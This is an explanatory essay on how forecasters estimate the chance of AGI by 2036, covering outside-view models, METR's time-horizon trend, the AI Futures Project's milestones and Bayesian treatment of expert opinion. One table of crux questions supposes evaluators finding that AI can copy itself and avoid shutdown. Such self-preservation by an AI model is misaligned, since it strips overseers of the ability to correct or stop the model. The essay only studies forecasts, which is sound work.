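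| Count starts in | First-year chance of 1/100 | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 5000 BC | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Davidson replied that ancient years should count for much less because technology advanced so slowly. Weighted by technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to 139 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 5000 BC then gives an estimate of 1.9%, compared with 0.1% without the weighting. This handles early start dates well, but late ones affect the estimate more when the first-year chance is high or when trials are defined by research or computing power. For example, starting in 2000 raised Davidson's high estimate based on researcher-years from 15% to 25%.

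**There is no clear "trial".** AGI research doesn't divide neatly into separate attempts that each succeed or fail. Davidson replied that the size of the unit makes no difference if the forecaster sets the chance over a long period, such as 25% in a century, and works backwards. Switching from years to months then creates more trials with a smaller chance each. But this doesn't settle whether to define trials by years, researchers or computing power, a choice that moved his central estimate from 4% to 15%. That choice depends on what the forecaster thinks drives progress in AI.

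Critics say that a constant yearly chance of success misdescribes nearly every invention, because early attempts have no chance of succeeding and later ones build on them. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people tried, but by the late 1870s several inventors were close.

Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and tested models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these models, the chance of AGI is tiny at first and then rises for decades. When he kept the chance of success within a century at 25%, requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. In a model where the achievements had to come in order, the yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

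The models agree only because none of them includes an assumption about how many steps are left. If a forecaster knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, and gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three would be 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one were missing. The critics are therefore right that visible progress matters a great deal, but accounting for it requires evidence about AI itself, which Davidson deliberately left out of his method.

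Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and a careless forecaster could use the same method to give them a fair chance of success in the next decade. Davidson answered that alchemy needs different inputs because it started much earlier, has few researchers today, and is more likely to have an impossible goal. This is reasonable, but it confirms that the result depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about the inputs. He also conceded that these judgements may be too coarse to respond to a small change in the definition of AGI. For instance, a forecaster could not use the method to estimate how much later AGI should arrive if the definition included physical work.

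Despite these problems, Epoch AI's staff rated Davidson's model the best of those that took an outside view, according to Epoch's review of AGI forecasts (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023).

### What the estimate leaves out

Davidson asked what probability of AGI someone would give if they had been in isolation since 1956. Once a year, this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. They don't know what current AI systems can do, so their estimate doesn't depend on it.

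Davidson presented the 8% as a starting point, not his overall view. He left out the achievements of AI systems, experts' forecasts and any estimate of how much work remains, and he expected readers to adjust the figure for all of them. He also considered only the first digit of his results meaningful.

His main claim was that decades of failure are a poor reason to dismiss AGI. If the chance of success in the first year of research was 1/300, the probability of success within ten years is 3.2% at the start of research and 2.6% after 70 years of failure. A forecaster who gives a much lower number must have another reason, such as believing that AGI was always likely to take many centuries. The failures are stronger evidence against a confident prediction that AGI would come quickly.

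The 8% also needs correcting for the time that has passed. Davidson calculated that his central estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Another year without it lowers the figure to roughly 4%, if research and computing power have grown as he assumed. This is well below the 15% implied by LEAP's experts, which is the lowest figure from any of the expert groups.

Davidson left evidence from actual AI systems out of the estimate. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, since AI was not close to matching people at work such as writing a novel or conducting scientific research. AI now solves open problems in mathematics, so the evidence seems more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it.

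## How do forecasters turn trends in AI progress into a range of dates?

Timeline models start from what AI systems can do, which Davidson's outside view deliberately ignored. A forecaster picks a measurable quantity, such as the length of tasks AI completes, estimates how fast it is growing, and decides what level would count as AGI. The forecast date is when the quantity would reach that level.

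Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so forecasters give each one a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the date AGI would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of those dates that fall before the end of 2036 is the model's probability of AGI by then.

| Type of model | Measured quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation that developers can afford for one training run | An amount of computation comparable to a brain's, or to evolution's |
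| Time horizon | Length of software task that AI completes | A task that takes a person months or years |
| Coding uplift | How much faster AI makes software engineers | A speed-up so large that the engineers are no longer needed |

Forecasters can measure the current level and its past growth, but they have to choose the threshold largely by judgement because nobody has seen an AGI.

The best-known early model had an especially uncertain threshold. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI using "biological anchors". These included the two that Davidson also used, the computation done by a human brain and by evolution. The second is about 10¹⁷ times the first. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, algorithms and budgets to get a median date of about 2050, which she revised to about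 2040 two years later.

Forecasters have since largely replaced biological anchors with measurements of what AI systems can do, which they can compare with new results every few months. Cotra now works at METR, which produces the most widely used of these measurements.

### Extending METR's trend

METR measures time horizons by fitting a curve that shows how an AI agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

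The wait until AI reaches a longer time horizon is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target hours ÷ 27)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, and a year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away. The last column of this table shows the dates if the doubling time is twice as long.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
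|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year | October 2028 | August 2030 |
| A 40-year career | May 2030 | October 2033 |

The slower rate is close to the long-run average. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110 days.

When growth is this fast, the choice of threshold has little effect on the date. Making the task ten times longer delays the date by one year at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. A forecaster might be 80% sure that the doubling time will be between 3.6 and 7.2 months, and 80% sure that the threshold is between a month's work and a career's. If both inputs have lognormal distributions, AI passes the threshold by the end of 2036 in more than 99% of draws.

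That result is much too confident to use as a probability of AGI, because the calculation treats it as certain that the trend will continue and that a long enough time horizon on METR's tasks amounts to AGI.

### What the calculation leaves out

The doubling time may keep changing. If each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, AI would reach a one-year horizon in January 2030 but a 40-year horizon only in 2037. If each took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

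Past data can't show which of these is right. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR found that constant doubling fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR also rejects a curve that eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks just like steady doubling, so the good fit doesn't show how long the trend will last.

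METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, for three reasons:

- The people who set the task times were new to each project, so they were slower than an employee who knows it well.
- The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.
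- The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores fall substantially when people judge the whole result.

The third reason may be the most important, since AI's large gains in mathematics also came on work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

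OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the comparison is rough. Results also varied widely by type of work. The agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run OpenAI's models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

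If real work stayed ten times harder for AI than METR's tasks, AI's progress on real work would lag its progress on those tasks by only about a year at the current pace. But the gap may be growing, which would be more serious. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that projections based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than those projections from June to October.

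Naam's comparison has limitations. It covers only four months, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. Some real tasks may also be impossible as described, and if more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% success. Still, a slower growth rate in real work would delay AGI far more than a fixed gap would.

Errors in the human task times matter less. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would move every date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every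 version of the analysis.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has built the most detailed public timeline model. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because the event could come many years after that year but only a few years before it.

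The group forecasts three milestones.

| Milestone | When it is reached | How it differs from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Covers only software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Covers only AI research |
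| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Requires more skill than many definitions of AGI, but customers need not be able to buy it |

Of the three, TED-AI is the closest to AGI. In the model, the other two are steps toward it, because AI that can write software and do research would speed up the development of better AI.

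### From January to August 2026

In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Both moved their dates earlier in April and again in August, when their colleague Brendan Halstead also published a forecast. The last column of this table gives an estimated probability for 2036, calculated from each person's August median and 90% date by assuming a lognormal curve.

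| | January median | April median | August median | August 80% range | AC by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 | Over 95% |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 | 80% |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | 70% |

The three use the same model and the same public data, so one range spans three years and another 43 because they judged the inputs differently. They also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Their probabilities therefore don't allow for a deliberate slowdown, and none of the dates in the table is a forecast of AGI.

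In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. New models had continued METR's fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years in January to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total of about a year and a half.

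By August the group was dissatisfied with using time horizons to set the threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help.

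Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Using a threshold of 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

The current uplift is harder to estimate than the threshold. Even with the same doubling time and threshold, different estimates of the current uplift lead to very different dates.

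| Estimate of current uplift | Uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of programmers, low end | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| The same study, high end | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's survey of its staff | 4 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo chose a number between the two and set the doubling time partly by deferring to other researchers' impressions. The model calculates a date from these opinions, so the date is no more certain than they are.

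Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and got dates similar to those from time horizons and uplift. They considered this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three methods are used only to estimate the computing power needed for an Automated Coder, and the rest of the model is the same each time.

### The November update

On 5 November METR published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive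 of the three.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
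| Extend the share of research work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much more uplift each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The last method starts with thousands of simulated futures and discards those in which AI is not speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a standard way to incorporate new evidence, but here it discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations. If the model failed because it left something out, the few remaining simulations may match November by coincidence and predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

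METR's estimate is also uncertain. At the bottom of its range, AI would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast, which would have been much less surprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that the redactions included its analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check that analysis, which matters most for extending the trend.

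Some people who found the report convincing still gave later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and said it would be surprising not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### Obstacles that a trend may miss

People who expect AGI much later generally accept that AI is improving quickly at software, but they doubt that this will carry over to everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about the step from there to TED-AI. That step may require data from other kinds of work, such as whether a new product succeeded, and automating AI research wouldn't necessarily make that data faster to collect.

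Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick, because a company could use its AI researcher to build better AI. This AI might also invent methods that learn from much less data, as people do. The disagreement is largely about whether AI lacks good learning methods or experience of the world, and faster progress in coding doesn't settle it.

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limited computing power can hold back research even when AI speeds up the thinking. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the other half 20 times faster, the whole project is only 1.9 times faster. OpenAI wrote in September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration*, that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's measures of coding and experiments.

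Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to the acceleration, which could fade when the supply of chips grows more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers to slow. Their model can still predict faster progress because, in the model, AI's own research more than makes up for this slowdown.

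**Slow deployment.** A company could have TED-AI for years before selling it, because of safety problems, regulation or the cost of running it. That wait wouldn't affect the AI Futures Project's dates, but it would delay AGI under LEAP's definition, which requires a commercial product. It would also delay any effect on society.

Governments or companies could decide to slow AI development. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics and the economy increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that the methods behind successful technical forecasts work badly on them. For example, extrapolating a trend can't show whether the United States and China will agree to a pause.

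Forecasters can account for a deliberate slowdown by estimating its probability separately. Suppose a slowdown is 30% likely, and TED-AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 without one and a 40% chance with one. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%. The 80% figure applies only if nobody intervenes to slow AI progress.

Publishing the forecast may also change the chance of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues published their November update quickly because they want AI companies to pause, or at least to slow down substantially. If companies slowed down, AI would probably arrive later than forecast, but the delay would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

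### Mixing models

A single model can't account for the possibility that its structure is wrong. Widening the ranges of its inputs helps only a little, as the probability of more than 99% from METR's trend showed. A weighted average of the probabilities from several models with different assumptions works better.

Suppose a forecaster considers three models of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Model | Weight | AGI by the end of 2036 | Contribution |
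|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development, and the gains carry over to other work | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Software trends continue, but other work improves more slowly | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Limited computing power, missing data or a long pause holds AI back | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Mixture | 100% | | 46% |

The mixture gives a 46% probability of AGI by 2036. Only the second model gives a similar figure on its own; the first gives a probability close to 100%, and the third gives one close to zero.

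The weights affect the result more than the details of the first model do. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first model to the third lowers the result from 46% to 37%. Refining the first model so that it gives 99% instead of 95% raises the result by only about one point.

The models also have to differ in the assumptions that people dispute. In August each AI Futures author assigned weights to time horizons, uplift and revenue, but all three methods extend a trend towards the same milestone. A mixture of them doesn't represent the view that progress in software won't carry over to other work. Forecasters have to judge how much weight to give that view, and results on work that a computer can't check would be better evidence about it than another doubling of METR's time horizon.

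## How should expert opinion and new evidence change the estimate?

Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is that a panel of experts thinks AGI is fairly close, the forecaster has to estimate how much more likely the panel would be to think so if AGI were coming by the end of 2036 than if it were not.

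A forecaster might start with a prior of 10%, near the top of the range that the historical record supports. They might judge that a panel like this would call AGI fairly close in 60% of cases if it was coming by 2036, and in 15% of cases if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%.

Both percentages are guesses, and people easily forget to estimate the second, which is the chance that experts would think AGI was close even if it wasn't. Fluent chatbots and record investment might have persuaded many of them even if AGI was still 50 years away. The more likely that is, the weaker their opinion is as evidence that AGI is close.

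### Treating an opinion as data

Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) described ways for a decision maker to merge several experts' distributions into one for use in a Bayesian analysis. Peter Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) presented the first fully Bayesian theory of expert advice. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved a simple rule for using one well-calibrated expert's judgment about a continuous quantity, such as a date. The decision maker multiplies the expert's probabilities by their own and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

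Applying the same multiplication to a yes-or-no question can lower the forecaster's estimate even when the expert gives a higher probability. If the forecaster says 10% and the expert says 30%, the products are 0.1 × 0.3 for yes and 0.9 × 0.7 for no, which rescale to a 4.5% probability of yes. This happens because the calculation assumes that an expert with no evidence would say 50%. An expert who started at 10% and rose to 30% must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which should raise the forecaster's 10% to 30% as well.

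Dennis Lindley argued in *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (1986) that one of Morris's axioms was unsatisfactory because it led to a conflict between the discrete and continuous cases. In *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, published the same year, Robert Clemen pointed out the more practical problem that Morris's multiplication doesn't account for overlap between what the decision maker and the expert know. For AGI the overlap is large, since both have usually seen the same trends.

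The odds formula also shows how much trust in a group it takes to adopt its forecast outright. These ratios would move a 10% prior to each group's figure.

| Group | AGI by the end of 2036 | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 15% | 1.6 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI, HLMI question) | 25% | 3 |
| Metaculus | 65% | 17 |
| AI safety leaders | 70% | 21 |

Someone who starts at 10% and adopts the safety leaders' 70% is assuming that they would be 21 times more likely to give that answer if AGI was coming by 2036 than if it wasn't. That is hard to believe of a group whose members mostly chose their careers because they expected AGI soon.

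### How records and incentives change the ratio

A source with a strong incentive to make a claim will often make it whether or not it is true, so the claim's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AGI is coming by 2036 | Chance if it is not | Ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company leader says AGI is near | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| A sceptical professor says AGI is near | 20% | 4% | 5 | 36% |
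| A sceptical professor says AGI is far off | 80% | 96% | 0.83 | 8% |

The professor's change of mind is strong evidence because it is rare and possibly embarrassing. For the same reason, a company leader who changed a forecast to a date five years later would deserve more attention than one who repeated the old forecast.

A good forecasting record can raise the ratio again. 80,000 Hours argues against dismissing company leaders entirely, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months. If they had been predicting that everything was imminent regardless of the facts, their forecasts should have turned out much worse. This supports a ratio above 1.2, though a good record over 18 months is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2036.

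The way an opinion reaches the forecaster matters too. A reporter looking for a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 will find one whether or not AGI will arrive by then, so the quotation has a likelihood ratio near 1 even if the researcher is honest and well informed.

### A second panel

If a second panel gives the same answer and has a ratio of 4, the forecaster can multiply the odds by 4 again only if the panels are independent. The odds then become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If both panels relied on exactly the same evidence, the estimate stays at 31%.

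Most real cases fall in between, so the forecaster needs the likelihood ratio for the second panel's answer given the first panel's answer. For example, once the first panel has called AGI close, the second might agree 90% of the time if AGI is coming by 2036 and 60% of the time if it is not. The second panel's ratio is then only 1.5 (90% / 60%), and the final probability is 40%.

Adding more experts helps little if their errors are strongly correlated. If the errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then *n* experts provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts provide slightly less information than two independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, they provide about as much as one and a quarter.

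### Counting a trend twice

The same mistake can happen with one panel and a graph. A forecaster starting at 10% might give METR's time-horizon trend a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the estimate to 25%, and then multiply the odds by 4 for the panel, which raises it to 57%. But if the panel called AGI close mainly because of METR's trend, a forecaster who has seen the graph would already expect that answer. The panel might then have an 80% chance of giving it if AGI was coming and 60% if not, a ratio of 1.33. The total ratio is 3 × 1.33, or 4, which brings the estimate back to 31%.

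A simpler safeguard is to sort the evidence by date. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, so their 15% already reflects their view of METR's results up to then, but not the mathematical proofs from that autumn. If those proofs were one and a half times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, they raise the estimate from 15% to 21%. Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind in November should then add very little, because he gave the same proofs as a major reason for it.

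### Years that pass without AGI

The passage of time without the event is also evidence. Pruss (2023) describes a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek about a cable technician who will arrive between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. If all hours are equally likely, the technician is as likely to come in the morning as in the afternoon. If nobody has come by 10 a.m., half of the morning has gone but none of the afternoon has, so the chance of an afternoon visit rises to two thirds.

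AGI may never arrive, so each year without it can also lower the probability that it ever will. The effect depends on the question and on the shape of the forecaster's curve. This table shows what happens to three Weibull curves, each with a median at the end of 2046, if five years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else.

| Hazard over time | By the end of 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | By the end of 2036, seen from the end of 2031 | Within ten years, seen from the end of 2031 | New median year |
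|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.7) | 35% | 15% | 26% | 2058 |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 29% | 16% | 29% | 2051 |
| Rising (*k* = 3) | 8% | 7% | 25% | 2047 |

The chance of AGI by 2036 falls in every row because the deadline is closer. The chance of AGI within the next ten years falls for the first forecaster, stays the same for the second and triples for the third, who always expected the obstacles to take a while to overcome. A forecaster who reports "ten years away" every year may therefore be stubborn or believe in a constant hazard.

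As time passes without the event, slower forecasts also deserve more weight. For example, someone might give equal weight to two forecasts, one with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and the other with a 2% chance. If AGI has not arrived by then, they should give the faster forecast only about a third of the total weight.

### Which results are worth waiting for

A near-term result is more useful the more its probability depends on whether AGI arrives early or late. Here are two possible milestones for the end of 2028, with illustrative probabilities and a starting estimate of 31%.

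| Milestone | Chance if AGI is coming by 2036 | Chance if it is not | Estimate if reached | Estimate if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon passes one month | 99% | 90% | 33% | 4% |
| AI runs a small company for a year without help | 50% | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The time horizon gets more attention, but both sides already expect it to keep growing. Another record would therefore barely change the estimate, while a failure to reach one month would change it a great deal. The second milestone is informative whether or not it is met, because the two sides disagree about whether progress on checkable software tasks will carry over to ordinary work.

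### A search for questions that change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions with people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

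Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's view and tried to think of "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and a few into questions meant to take about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability they would then give to a catastrophe by 2100. The organizers used these answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe implied by a no.

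The two sides hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not to the other side's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

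This table shows the median answers to four of the questions.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
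| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Answering the first question would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%, with the expected difference for a typical pair of opponents shrinking from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Faster economic growth, often named as a warning sign, had no informational value for the median person in either group. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, but both groups had expected such results to change their estimates of catastrophe very little.

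Participants on each side put a lot of weight on whether people they trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would signal surprising new information. Relying on trusted people in this way could also make a group slow to react, if each member waits for the others.

The results may understate how much indicators can help forecast when AGI will arrive. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would follow, most of which lies far beyond 2030. By contrast, 2030 is more than a third of the way through the period for a forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2036.

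There may also be more informative questions to ask. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) developed 75 questions from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, the sample was very small, and the superforecasters were predicting their own reactions, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

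### Why revisions should not be predictable

A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance today and expects to give it 40% next year already has a reason to say 40%. Pruss calls a Bayesian's credences a "martingale", meaning that the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, equals the one they hold now. In the milestone table, 33% and 4% average 31% when weighted this way, and so do 69% and 20%.

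The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4 in 2023. He argued that their reaction made sense if the model was better than they had expected, but that if they had expected models to get that good, they should have been worried already.

The rule constrains the average of the possible later estimates, so an estimate can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036, with a constant hazard, has a 98% chance of seeing a year pass without AGI and lowering the estimate to 18%, and a 2% chance of seeing AGI arrive, which raises it to 100%. The average is still 20%. Similarly, in the cable technician example, there is a 75% chance that by 10 a.m. an afternoon visit will look more likely than before, and a 25% chance that the technician will already have come.

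The rule also limits how likely an estimate is to rise substantially. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, which is one reason the sceptics' expected changes were so small. Similarly, someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 15% chance can expect at most a 30% chance of their estimate ever reaching 50%.

### Do shrinking timelines show a bias?

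According to 80,000 Hours, every group of experts it reviewed has moved its AGI dates earlier in recent years. The direction of these changes looks predictable, and the passage of time alone should have pushed most dates later. Some people conclude that forecasters are biased and that everyone should move their dates even earlier.

Metaculus's AGI forecast changed the most, from a median of 50 years away in 2020 to a median of 2033 in February 2026. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the 2020 forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and the 2026 forecast implies about 65%. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 20% will reach 65% at most 31% of the time (20/65), so a rise this large is unusual but not shocking.

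*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a more formal test. If people update rationally, the amount their beliefs move should on average match the amount their uncertainty falls. The Metaculus crowd moved from 20% to 65%, which raised its uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.23 on a standard measure, *p*(1 − *p*). That is suspicious, but the rule holds only on average, so one series of forecasts cannot show whether a crowd regularly breaks it.

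The groups' rises are not independent evidence, because the groups were all reacting to the unexpected success of large language models. If five groups each had a 31% chance of such a rise and moved independently, the chance of all five rising would be about 0.3%. With a single surprise moving them all, that chance could be close to 31%. The same applies to the underestimate of AI that experts and superforecasters shared in the 2022 tournament.

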